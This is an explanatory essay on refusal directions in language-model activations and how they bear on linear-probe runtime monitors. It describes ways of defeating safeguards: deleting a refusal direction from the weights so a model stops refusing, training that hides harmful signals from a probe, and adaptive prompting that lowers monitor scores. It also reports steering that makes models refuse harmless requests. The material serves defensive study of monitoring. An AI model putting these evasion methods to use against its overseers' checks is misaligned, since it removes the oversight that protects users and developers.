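# Does concentrating safety behavior in a few internal directions help or hurt runtime monitoring?

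## What a runtime monitor reads, and what it means for safety behavior to be concentrated

Developers train large language models to decline requests that could help someone do serious harm, but the training sometimes fails. Some developers therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate system that checks requests or responses while the model is in use and can block an answer or send the case to a stricter check. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind works on monitors because current methods of training a model to reject harmful queries are not robust enough alone. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for the wider practice of combining safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards, so that the failure of any one does less damage.

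A monitor can be a second language model that reads the conversation. Kramár and colleagues point out that this can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A cheaper monitor uses numbers that the first model already computes while answering. How well this works depends on where the effects of safety training lie among those numbers. If they lie in one compact place, a very small program can read them, but they are also easier for someone to find and remove.

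### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the lists of the current and earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write it as x with one index for the token's position and one for the layer. Each list holds between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers in the mid-sized open models that Tsatsos (2026) studies in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible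 next token.

An activation is thus a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one. An activation's projection on a direction measures how far it extends along that direction, and is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Directions matter because networks seem to represent features of their input as directions. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", for example, gives a gender direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this idea the linear representation hypothesis and regard it as well supported but by no means trivial. Where it holds, a large projection on a feature's direction means that the feature is strongly present.

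Models acquire safety behavior mostly in post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large quantities of text, which gives it general linguistic ability and knowledge of the world. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes post-training as adapting the model to follow instructions and behave helpfully, usually by using example answers first and then a reward for preferred answers. To teach refusal, developers mix ordinary prompts with toxic prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) states that a toxic share of about 5% is often sufficient.

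Researchers studying the results of this training often refer to the refusal direction, which is the average activation on a set of harmful requests minus the average on a set of harmless ones. An experimenter can raise or suppress refusal by changing activations along this direction.

### A linear probe and its errors

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each number in the activation and one offset b:

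score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor flags the request. To find the weights, a developer collects activations from requests labelled harmful or harmless and fits an ordinary statistical classifier to them. A few hundred examples can be enough, according to Tsatsos. The main model has already computed x, so the monitor adds a few thousand multiplications per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, starts from a probe that converts the weighted sum into a probability at every token. Probes in practical use differ mainly in how they combine the tokens.

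A linear probe detects only changes along its weight vector w. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the probe has weights 0.6 and 0.8 and no offset. The activation (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The activation (6, −2) is a distance of 5 away, but it also scores 3.6 − 1.6 = 2. Movement perpendicular to w, however large, does not change the score. An activation with thousands of dimensions has thousands of directions perpendicular to w, and a model may encode a great deal of information in them.

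A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through. Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless requests the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses one of the four harmful requests, a false negative rate of 25%, and flags one of the five harmless requests, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the probe then misses half of the harmful requests.

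Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful requests caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Google's *Classification*, a tutorial page, explains that AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, and the harmful one scores higher in 17 of them, so AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

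A monitor with a high AUROC can still be unusable because harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a 1% false positive rate produces 9,999 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore give false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight when they choose a threshold. The rarity of harmful requests also makes a cascade appealing, in which a monitor that uses little compute passes only uncertain cases to one that uses more.

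### Spread over neurons, or spread over directions

A linear probe can still work when safety behavior is called "distributed", because people use that word for two different arrangements, and only one of them causes problems for the probe.

A neuron corresponds to a single coordinate of a layer. Elhage and colleagues use the word only for layers whose architecture makes the individual coordinates special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. A direction can align with one neuron or combine thousands.

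Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, and safety training adds the same shift to its activation on every harmful request. The shift has length 10 and is spread equally across the neurons, so each moves by 10/64, or about 0.16. If each neuron also varies independently between requests with a standard deviation of 1, anyone watching a single neuron would miss the shift. But a probe with every weight equal to 1/64 adds up the small movements and recovers the full 10, while the ordinary variation in its score still has a standard deviation of only 1. A shift of length 10 in one neuron would be no easier for a probe to detect. Olah (2023), in the informal note *Distributed Representations*, describes this kind of code as distributed only in a trivial sense, because rotating the axes turns it into one that nobody would call distributed. An edit along that one direction also cancels the shift in all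 4,096 neurons at once.

Suppose instead that different requests use different directions, so that questions about weapons move the activation along one direction and questions about fraud move it along a perpendicular one. A probe aligned with the weapons direction would give fraud questions no extra score. A probe pointing between the two directions would respond to both shifts, but more weakly to each. Deleting the weapons direction would not change the response to fraud questions.

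So a claim that safety behavior is concentrated needs a unit, either directions or neurons. A mechanism can occupy one direction and involve every neuron in a layer, and a group of fifty neurons has room for fifty perpendicular directions. For linear probes and for deletion, the number of directions matters. Researchers estimate it with measures such as stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix divided by its squared largest singular value. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) applies stable rank to refusal.

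Even a probe that works perfectly doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. Olah describes an imaginary layer with a separate neuron for each combination of shape and color. A linear probe for "red" succeeds because it can add up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, but it seems wrong to say the layer has a "red" feature. Similarly, a developer may find one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests without having found anything the model uses when it refuses. To find out whether the model uses that direction, one has to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes.

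### Recognition, refusal and output

A monitor might try to read the model's recognition that a request is harmful, its decision to refuse, or its output.

Researchers compute these directions at different points in the text. In a chat model's input, a few fixed formatting tokens follow the user's instruction and mark where the answer begins. In *HARC*, a study with Microsoft, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compute the refusal direction at those formatting tokens. At the last token of the instruction, they compute a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful, whether or not it refuses. The idea of separating the two comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chua and colleagues also compute both directions from the response tokens, since a model might register harm in what it is writing after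 missing it in the request.

The stage a monitor reads affects what an operator can learn. A monitor that reads the refusal decision mostly shows what the model is about to do anyway. If clever phrasing has stopped the model from refusing, it has probably lowered the monitor's score too, so the monitor raises no alarm in the case it was meant to catch. A monitor that reads whether the model recognizes harm can flag a request that the model represents as harmful but is about to answer. It can also identify a harmless request that the model is about to refuse. It cannot detect harm that the model does not recognize.

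Output monitoring covers some of those cases, but it acts later, when part of the answer may already be on the user's screen. An answer that looks innocent by itself can also look very different beside the question that prompted it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a classifier that examines only the output from an exchange classifier, which examines the output together with the request.

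### Users, weight holders and training

How much concentration matters depends on who or what is working against the monitor, and on what they can touch.

Most users of a hosted model control only their own text. Chua and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who can revise prompts over many turns but cannot change the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its computations), the developer's standing instructions or the training data. This attacker cannot delete a direction and can only look for wording that produces activations with a low score. The serious threat is an adaptive attacker, who adjusts the attack to the defense in place. A monitor's error rate on a fixed collection of old attacks may be a poor guide to its error rate against such an attacker.

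Someone who holds the weights has far more power. Labunets considers such access realistic for open models, compromised insiders, theft and sufficiently capable adversaries. A weight holder can delete a model's component along one direction, which is called direction removal, and this may disable refusal if refusal depends on that direction alone. The monitor often doesn't matter in this situation, because someone running a private copy has no reason to run the probe that came with it. It still matters if an insider tampers with a model that a company continues to serve and monitor.

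The remaining source of pressure arises without an attacker, when developers train a model to get a low score from the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this deliberately by including the probe's score in the training loss, so that each update pushes activations toward the side of the boundary classified as harmless. Training can lower the score by removing the unwanted behavior, or by leaving the behavior in place and moving the part of the activations that reveals it into directions perpendicular to w. Much may depend on whether the developers keep the probe fixed throughout (a frozen probe) or refit it as the model changes (a continuously updated probe). Milder pressure of the same sort could arise by accident if a company kept choosing the model versions that set off the fewest alarms.

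Suppose safety training changes a model's activations along one direction. A probe with a few thousand weights can read that direction with very little compute. But anyone who has the model's weights then needs to delete only one direction, and a training process needs to reduce only one number, the activation along it. Spreading the change over many directions might protect refusal against a single deletion but give a small probe a weaker signal. Whether developers face that trade-off depends on whether the probe reads the same direction that refusal needs. If a monitor tracks the model's recognition of harm and an attacker deletes a separate refusal direction, the monitor may keep working after the model stops refusing.

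## Theory: why training can concentrate refusal, and what that does to a detector

Safety training often concentrates its effects in a few directions, though it could in principle spread them over thousands. Labunets proposes that one reason is that many refusals in the training data begin with the same word. The argument concerns supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example answers.

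### How an opening word moves an activation

Suppose a training example pairs a harmful request with an answer that begins "I'm sorry". The model reads the request and computes a last-layer activation h at the position where the answer will start. Every token k in the vocabulary has an output vector w_k with as many entries as h. The product w_k·h, plus a constant that doesn't affect the argument, is the token's raw score. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

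p_k = exp(w_k·h) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h)

The training loss for the first token of the refusal, r, is −log p_r. It is zero if the model gives r a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Written out, the loss is −w_r·h + log Σ_j exp(w_j·h). Differentiating the first term with respect to h gives −w_r. Differentiating the second gives the average of all the output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. The gradient is therefore

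g = −w_r + Σ_k p_k w_k = W(p − e_r)

where W is the matrix whose columns are the output vectors, p is the list of probabilities, and e_r is a list with 1 in position r and 0 everywhere else. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h along w_r − Wp. That is toward the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from the mix of tokens that the model currently predicts.

The request enters this formula only through p. If every refusal starts with the same token, the pushes all contain the same w_r and differ only in Wp. Labunets adds the condition that Wp must not cancel or outweigh w_r.

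A made-up vocabulary of four words, "Sorry", "No", "Sure" and "Here", shows the effect. Their output vectors are perpendicular and have length one, so each push is e_r − p. For request A the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and for request B it gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. If both refusals begin with "Sorry", the pushes are (0.9, −0.1, −0.6, −0.2) and (0.9, −0.1, −0.2, −0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.87, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. If the refusal to B begins with "No" instead, its push becomes (−0.1, 0.9, −0.2, −0.6) and the cosine similarity falls to 0.05.

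Labunets analyzes only the first token's loss, although later tokens also contribute. There is some evidence that the first few matter most. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training changed the next-token probabilities of a Llama and a Gemma model far more at the start of an answer than later on. On a set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that training emphasizes early tokens partly because each one influences all later predictions, so the weights behind it receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

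Those two models are old, and current ones may open their refusals in more varied ways. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,200 responses to harmful prompts from 16 recent models and found that the refusals were still mostly explicit. It defines an explicit refusal as one containing a phrase that directly negates the requested action. That phrase can come after an explanation, so explicit refusals needn't start with the same word.

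### Stable rank and repeated openings

To measure how much a set of pushes has in common, one can stack the N gradients as the rows of a matrix M and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . The square of σ₁ is the total squared length of the rows along the single direction where that total is largest. The square of σ₂ is the largest such total along any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. All the squares together add up to the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries. In these terms, the stable rank is

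sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / σ₁² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank equals 1 if all rows lie along one line, and N if the rows are perpendicular and equally long. The ordinary rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small, so it is a poor guide to concentration. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives the example of an n-by-n matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Its rank is n, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3.

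Labunets first applies the measure to the training targets alone. Let E be the matrix whose rows are the lists e_r for N refusals. If c_k refusals begin with token k, which is a share f_k = c_k/N, then

sr(E) = N / max c_k = 1 / max f_k

Each row contains a single 1, so the squared entries sum to N. Rows for the same opening are identical, and rows for different openings are perpendicular. The total squared length along the axis for token k is therefore c_k, and σ₁² is the largest of these counts.

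For 80 refusals that all begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. For 80 refusals with 16 openings used five times each, it is 80/5 = 16. The stable rank depends heavily on how evenly the openings are used. If 65 of the 80 refusals begin with "I" and the other 15 each have a different opening, there are still 16 openings, but the stable rank is only 80/65, or about 1.2. Both of the common Llama openings start with "I", so a training set with the same distribution of openings as Llama's answers would have a stable rank of at most 1/0.961, or 1.04.

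The lemma describes the targets, but the gradients form a different matrix, (P − E)Wᵀ, where the rows of P are the model's predictions and Wᵀ is the transpose of W. If the model made similar predictions for all requests, those predictions would add a common component to every row and keep the stable rank low even when the openings vary. Multiplying by Wᵀ can also change the stable rank. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can take it to its minimum or maximum.

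The output matrix also discards part of the gradient, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has entries. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured this loss on ordinary web text for five model families, including the open OLMo 2 models. Between 95% and 99% of the gradient's norm lay in the part that the output matrix deletes. The surviving part had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to 0.3 with the full gradient. A high stable rank in the targets therefore guarantees very little about the activations, and one has to measure the part of the gradient that reaches them.

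Labunets did so in OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. The experiment used 80 harmful prompts that the instruction-tuned model refuses with an answer beginning "I". Labunets paired each prompt with a refusal drawn at random from a pool of phrases with different first tokens, computed the gradients without changing the model, and repeated this for pools of 1 to 16 phrases. The stable rank of the gradients generally rose with pool size. The increase soon leveled off at the last layer, as expected when P stays the same. It was larger in the middle layers, where removing the refusal direction has the most effect.

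### From the last layer to the middle layers

The chain rule gives the gradient at an earlier layer: multiply the later gradient by the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in one layer's activation alter the next layer's. Labunets considers an idealized case in which this matrix, J, is the same for all prompts. If κ is the ratio of J's largest singular value to its smallest, then

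sr(G)/κ² ≤ sr(GJ) ≤ κ² sr(G)

for a gradient matrix G. When κ is 1, the stable rank passes through unchanged. But the bound weakens quickly as layers accumulate. If κ were 2 at each of the eight steps from layer 15 back to layer 7, the stable rank could change by a factor of up to 4⁸, or about 65,000, in either direction. A bound that loose rules out nothing. The assumption of a shared J is also false for transformers, since attention patterns depend on the prompt.

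Labunets acknowledges both problems, and the measurements are more informative than the bound. Across the nine pool sizes, the stable rank at layer 7 was 1.9 to 2.5 times its value at layer 15. Labunets also fitted one linear map between the two layers for all 80 prompts, using the 20 strongest directions of the last-layer gradients. Those directions held 99.8% of the squared gradient length, yet even on the prompts used to fit the map, its error was 59% of the size of the layer-7 gradients. A shared linear step is therefore a rough description at best.

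Training changes activations only indirectly, by changing the weights, so the activations may move in a different direction from the gradient. To check this, Labunets took one tiny training step on each refusal, recorded how the activation moved, and restored the weights before the next step. At layer 7, steps toward refusals moved activations on average toward the refusal side of the refusal direction, while steps toward compliant answers or random English words moved them the other way.

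Labunets then compared these movements with the refusal residuals, which are the activations on harmful requests minus the mean activation on harmless ones. Both sets had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, although each contained 60 examples. At layer 7, the main axis of the movements moderately matched the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.56. The overlap in the remaining directions at that layer depended more on which prompts Labunets used than on whether the target answer was a refusal.

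These results fit the proposed mechanism, but they don't show that it created the refusal direction. The model had already learned to refuse, so the tiny steps show where further training would push it, which may differ from where the original training pushed it. The residuals' low stable rank could also come from a difference in style between the harmful and harmless prompts. Labunets computed it without subtracting the residuals' mean, so any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts would pull it toward 1.

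### When the working direction appears

The released OLMo checkpoints let researchers examine earlier stages of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on these models, describes a post-training sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (which trains on comparisons between answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Labunets used 60 harmful prompts to estimate a refusal direction at five checkpoints along this sequence.

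The base model, which had only been pre-trained, rarely refused, and removing its estimated refusal direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and removing the direction reduced refusals, so a working refusal direction was present by the end of this first post-training stage. At every later checkpoint, the direction was very similar and the stable ranks largely overlapped, but removing the direction reduced refusals much more.

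*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the refusal direction from a supervised fine-tuned version lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 99% to 79%. In the fully trained instruct version, the rate fell from 98% to 1%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to set the direction, while something in the later training makes refusal depend on it more. Labunets's derivation doesn't cover the later stages, which use different training objectives. The checkpoints also differ in their data and number of updates, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the change.

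Arditi and colleagues give a rival account of the direction's origin. They compared the refusal directions of several chat models with activations in the corresponding base models, on 128 harmful and harmless instructions. The base activations already aligned closely with the direction on harmful instructions and weakly on harmless ones, so they infer that fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports contrary evidence. The base model's own refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with the later ones, and removing it from the instruct model still left refusals at 95%. But the two tests measure different things. A base model can separate harmful from harmless text along the chat model's direction even if the difference between its own average activations on the two kinds of text lies mostly along other directions.

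*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the accounts, in which pre-training supplies much of the ability to recognize harm and fine-tuning connects it to refusal. Linear probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in base checkpoints, while activations in instruct checkpoints carried stronger and more specific evidence for refusal. The gradient formula is compatible with this view because it determines how the output must change, but not which feature of the request triggers the change. An existing representation of harm would be a convenient trigger because so many of the training examples share it.

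The connection takes time to become selective. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked the probability of refusal while fine-tuning a small Qwen model on safety data. In the early and middle phases, the probability rose to about 10% even for ordinary prompts. We would expect this if the model first learned a push toward refusal on all requests and only later restricted it to harmful ones.

### How much of this comes from the shared opening

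Work on other kinds of training data supports the idea that the form of an answer shapes the gradient. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as yes/no, multiple choice and structured data, and compared the resulting gradients with respect to the model's weights. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same answer format had a cosine similarity near 0.4 after a correction for noise, while those from the same benchmark with different formats had a similarity near zero. This ordering held at each OLMo post-training stage they tested. Their data contained no refusals, but the result makes it more plausible that refusals on unrelated subjects change a model's weights in a similar direction because they have a similar form.

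Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested how repeated openings in safety data affect refusal. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only how the safety answers were written. They then asked the models harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the questions in one such test set after training on a standard refusal sentence followed by an explanation. It answered 55% when the refusal sentence was phrased in 15 different ways, and 71% when the safety answers contained only the explanation. Adding "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation lowered the figure from 71% to 44%, though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. In all four cases the model complied with 2% of the requests in a standard harmful set.

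Repeating the same opening therefore seems to encourage indiscriminate refusal, whatever the opening says. Kim and Kim also found that the standard refusal sentence concentrated the model's first-token probabilities. They did not measure how many activation directions were involved in the change, so the link between this behavior and the geometry of the activations remains an inference.

However, a repeated opening may not be necessary for concentration, because narrow fine-tuning may tend to produce a single direction for reasons that have little to do with the first word of the answer. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines models fine-tuned on narrow tasks other than refusal, using LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weight matrices. It compares the vectors this addition contributed at 40 tokens, half from a training example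 and half from an unrelated passage. Almost every pair of vectors lay along the same line.

Varied refusals may also fail to spread the change across directions if their openings are random. Suppose each refusal in the four-word example begins with "Sorry" half the time and "No" half the time, whatever the request. The average push over many examples is then (0.4, 0.4, −0.6, −0.2) for request A and (0.4, 0.4, −0.2, −0.6) for request B. The cosine similarity of these averages is 0.78, almost as high as with a single opening, because most of the variation between individual gradients cancels. Lasting separate directions would require openings that depend on the type of request, or a training set small enough for the model to memorize which opening goes with which prompt. Labunets found that fine-tuning on varied refusals made direction removal less effective, but with only 40 prompts, and the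 effect might be smaller in a large dataset with randomly assigned openings.

### One probe against K groups

Suppose training does produce separate directions for separate kinds of request, as in the earlier case of weapons and fraud. The following idealized example, with invented numbers, shows how much this would reduce a detector's performance.

Harmless requests produce activations that are normally distributed around a central point, with a standard deviation of 1 along every direction. Harmful requests fall into K equally common groups. Each group has the same spread, but its center is shifted by 8 standard deviations along its own direction, which is perpendicular to those of the other groups. The matrix of these shifts has the same structure as the target matrix E with balanced openings, so its stable rank is K.

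A developer trains one linear probe along the difference between the harmful and harmless means, the same difference that gives the refusal direction. If the groups' directions are u₁ to u_K, the mean shift is (8/K)(u₁ + … + u_K). The sum of K perpendicular unit vectors has length √K, so the mean shift has length 8/√K. Each group's shift also has a projection of 8/√K on this mean direction. The probe's score therefore rises by 8 units if there is one group, but by only 2 if there are sixteen.

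The developer sets the threshold halfway between the harmless and harmful averages. With one group, the threshold is 4 units from each average. A normal variable strays that far in a given direction about 0.003% of the time, so this is both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. With sixteen groups, the threshold is only 1 unit from each average, and both error rates are about 16%.

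| Groups (K) | Rise in the single probe's score | Each error rate of the single probe | False positive rate of K separate probes, at most | Shift length left after removing the mean direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.013% | 87% |
| 16 | 2 | 16% | 0.05% | 97% |
| 64 | 1 | 31% | 0.2% | 99% |

The information is still in the activations, and separate probes can recover it. Suppose the developer trains sixteen probes, one along each group's direction, and flags a request if any of them scores above 4. Each probe has a false positive rate of 0.003%, so the sixteen together have a rate of at most 0.05%. A harmful request goes unflagged only if its own group's probe misses it, which happens at most 0.003% of the time.

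In a million requests, 100 of them harmful as before, the single probe would raise about 159,000 false alarms and the sixteen probes about 500. If the developer raised the single probe's threshold to match the sixteen probes' false positive rate, the single probe would catch only about 10% of harmful requests. Running sixteen linear probes still takes little compute, about 33,000 multiplications per token for a model the size of OLMo 2 1B.

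Suppose someone with access to the weights removes the mean direction. With one group, this erases the entire shift. With sixteen, each group loses its 2 units along the mean direction and keeps √(8² − 2²) = 7.75 units, or 97% of the original length. In both cases the single probe stops working, because it measures only the component that was removed. With sixteen groups, the separate probes would still work, because each group keeps 7.5 of its 8 units along its own direction. Removing all sixteen directions would erase everything, although Labunets notes that removing several directions is a practical attack only if they hold across prompts and the model keeps its other abilities.

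More directions thus make a single probe less accurate and refusal harder to remove. Several probes recover most of the accuracy if every group has labeled examples, but that condition is hard to meet. If the developer has examples from only fifteen of the sixteen groups, the last group's shift is perpendicular to every probe, so its requests set off the monitor no more often than harmless ones do, and the monitor misses about one harmful request in sixteen. With a single shared direction, examples on one subject would be enough to train a probe that works on all of them, which is probably the biggest advantage concentration offers a defender.

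### Assumptions that real models break

The directions for real groups are unlikely to be perpendicular. If every pair of the sixteen directions had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the single probe's score would rise by 5.8 units and each of its error rates would be about 0.2%. Removing the mean direction would still leave 68% of each shift. Partial overlap could give a developer both a fairly accurate single probe and some protection against removal, so the trade-off may be milder than the perpendicular case suggests.

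Unequal groups are worse for the single probe. Suppose 90% of the harmful training examples concern fraud and 10% concern weapons, with perpendicular shifts of 8 units. The mean direction captures 7.95 units of the fraud shift but only 0.88 of the weapons shift. The average error rate would be fairly low even though the probe missed most of the weapons requests, and an adaptive attacker would look for that kind of weakness.

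The noise in real activations also varies across directions and may be correlated, so a shift of a given length can be easy to detect along one direction and nearly undetectable along another. The length of the remaining shift also does not by itself determine whether the model refuses. A model that keeps 97% of a shift might refuse as before, or it might stop refusing because later layers respond mainly to the missing component. Labunets makes a related point about stable rank, which measures how concentrated a matrix is but not how strongly any direction influences refusal.

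The hardest assumption to meet may be that the developer knows the groups in advance. Research on detecting deception gives some idea of how much a detector's performance depends on this knowledge. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that their best universal probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing a probe for each type of deception with hindsight raised it by up to 0.108. Tests on synthetic data suggested that a developer could achieve the larger gain without hindsight, but only by knowing the type of deception beforehand. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead trains a single, more flexible probe that combines information across layers and token positions. It argues for richer training data because different forms of deception may lie along many directions at once. With a flexible probe, the developer doesn't have to sort the examples into groups,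 but the probe still has to learn from examples that cover those groups.

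## Measurements: how many directions carry what safety training adds

Most measurements of how far apart the directions for different refusals lie in real models start from the study by Arditi and colleagues. It covers 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers found a single direction they could use to turn refusal off or on.

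For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate refusal direction at every layer and each formatting token before the answer, then kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate prompts. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the chosen direction lowered refusal rates, and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. The researchers conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

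The effect of removing the direction varied by model and, for Llama-2, depended on whether the model kept its default standing instructions, which include safety guidelines. After removal, Llama-2 7B complied with 23% of harmful requests in a standard test with those instructions and 80% without them. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 4% and 63%. Qwen 7B complied with more than 70% either way. Evidently, something other than the removed direction could still make the Llama-2 models refuse. Further analysis suggested that the content of the instructions was not the whole explanation.

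### What adding and removing a direction can show

A direction can pass both tests without being the only one that carries refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of its activation's projections on two perpendicular directions, u and v, exceeds 5. A harmful request moves the activation 3 units along each, so the sum is 6 and the model refuses. Deleting either component leaves a sum of 3, and the model complies. Adding 6 units along either direction to a harmless activation at zero makes the model refuse. An experimenter who had found only one of the two directions would therefore call it necessary and sufficient. Deleting u would also leave the score of a probe along v unchanged at 3.

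Adding a direction is a weaker test than removing it, because adding raises refusal if the vector has any sizeable component along something that later layers respond to. Five mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with one such target, so adding a large enough multiple of any of them would induce refusal. But if an activation lies along the target, removing one of the five reduces its projection on the target by only about a fifth (0.45² ≈ 0.2). Removal therefore better distinguishes directions that matter a great deal from directions that merely overlap with them.

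### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues treated all harmful requests as one group and didn't examine refusals unrelated to safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts. Six sets concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The last contains harmless requests that look dangerous.

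In Gemma 2 9B, typical pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the other directions. These figures are uncertain for two reasons. Each average uses only 32 prompts, which adds noise that lowers cosine similarities, and most of the directions use the same harmless prompts, which may raise them.

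Yet adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. At the strength they report in detail, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences between directions, but the trade-off was also similar at weaker settings. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it isn't human, and the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

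Both findings can hold if the directions share a component. Suppose each direction combines, in equal parts, a common core and a component of its own, and all these components are perpendicular. Each direction then has a projection of 0.71 on the core, and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.71² = 0.5, in the middle of the measured range. If refusal in later layers depends only on the core, pushing 10 units along any of the eleven directions moves the activation 7.1 units along the core and raises the refusal rate by the same amount. The other components may determine the wording.

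Deleting different directions would still have different effects. If a request moves the activation 10 units along the hate-speech direction, deleting that direction erases the whole shift, but deleting the direction for incomplete requests lowers the projection on the core only from 7.1 to 3.5. Deleting the average of all eleven directions would lower that projection to zero for every kind of request. As in the sixteen-group example, separate probes could still read what remained, which here is about two thirds of each shift's length.

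On a common pool of prompts that the models had refused, removing the direction computed from a single set overturned 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14% to 39% in Llama 3 8B, and 1% to 74% in Qwen 7B, depending on the set. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets overturned 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama 3 8B, and 87% in Qwen 7B.

Joad and colleagues also report that removing the main safety direction made refusals collapse on safety prompts, while about 30% to 50% of refusals remained for incomplete requests and other kinds unrelated to safety. If the common pool contained many safety prompts, this seems inconsistent with the result there, where the same direction overturned only 2% to 14% of refusals. The mixed direction's advantage is large enough to hold despite this discrepancy, but the figures for individual directions are less reliable.

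The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look directly for a common core. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation into a few features from a long learned list, each with its own direction. A small group of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, and a larger number were active in only one or a few. Combining each set's leading features reproduced its refusal direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.85 to 0.97.

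A probe aligned with this core might catch kinds of harmful request missing from its training data, because refusals of them would probably use the core too. But it would also respond when the model declines a request that is incomplete or needs abilities the model lacks, and such requests are probably much more common than harmful ones. A monitor would need the parts specific to safety to keep its false positive rate down, but Joad and colleagues did not build a monitor.

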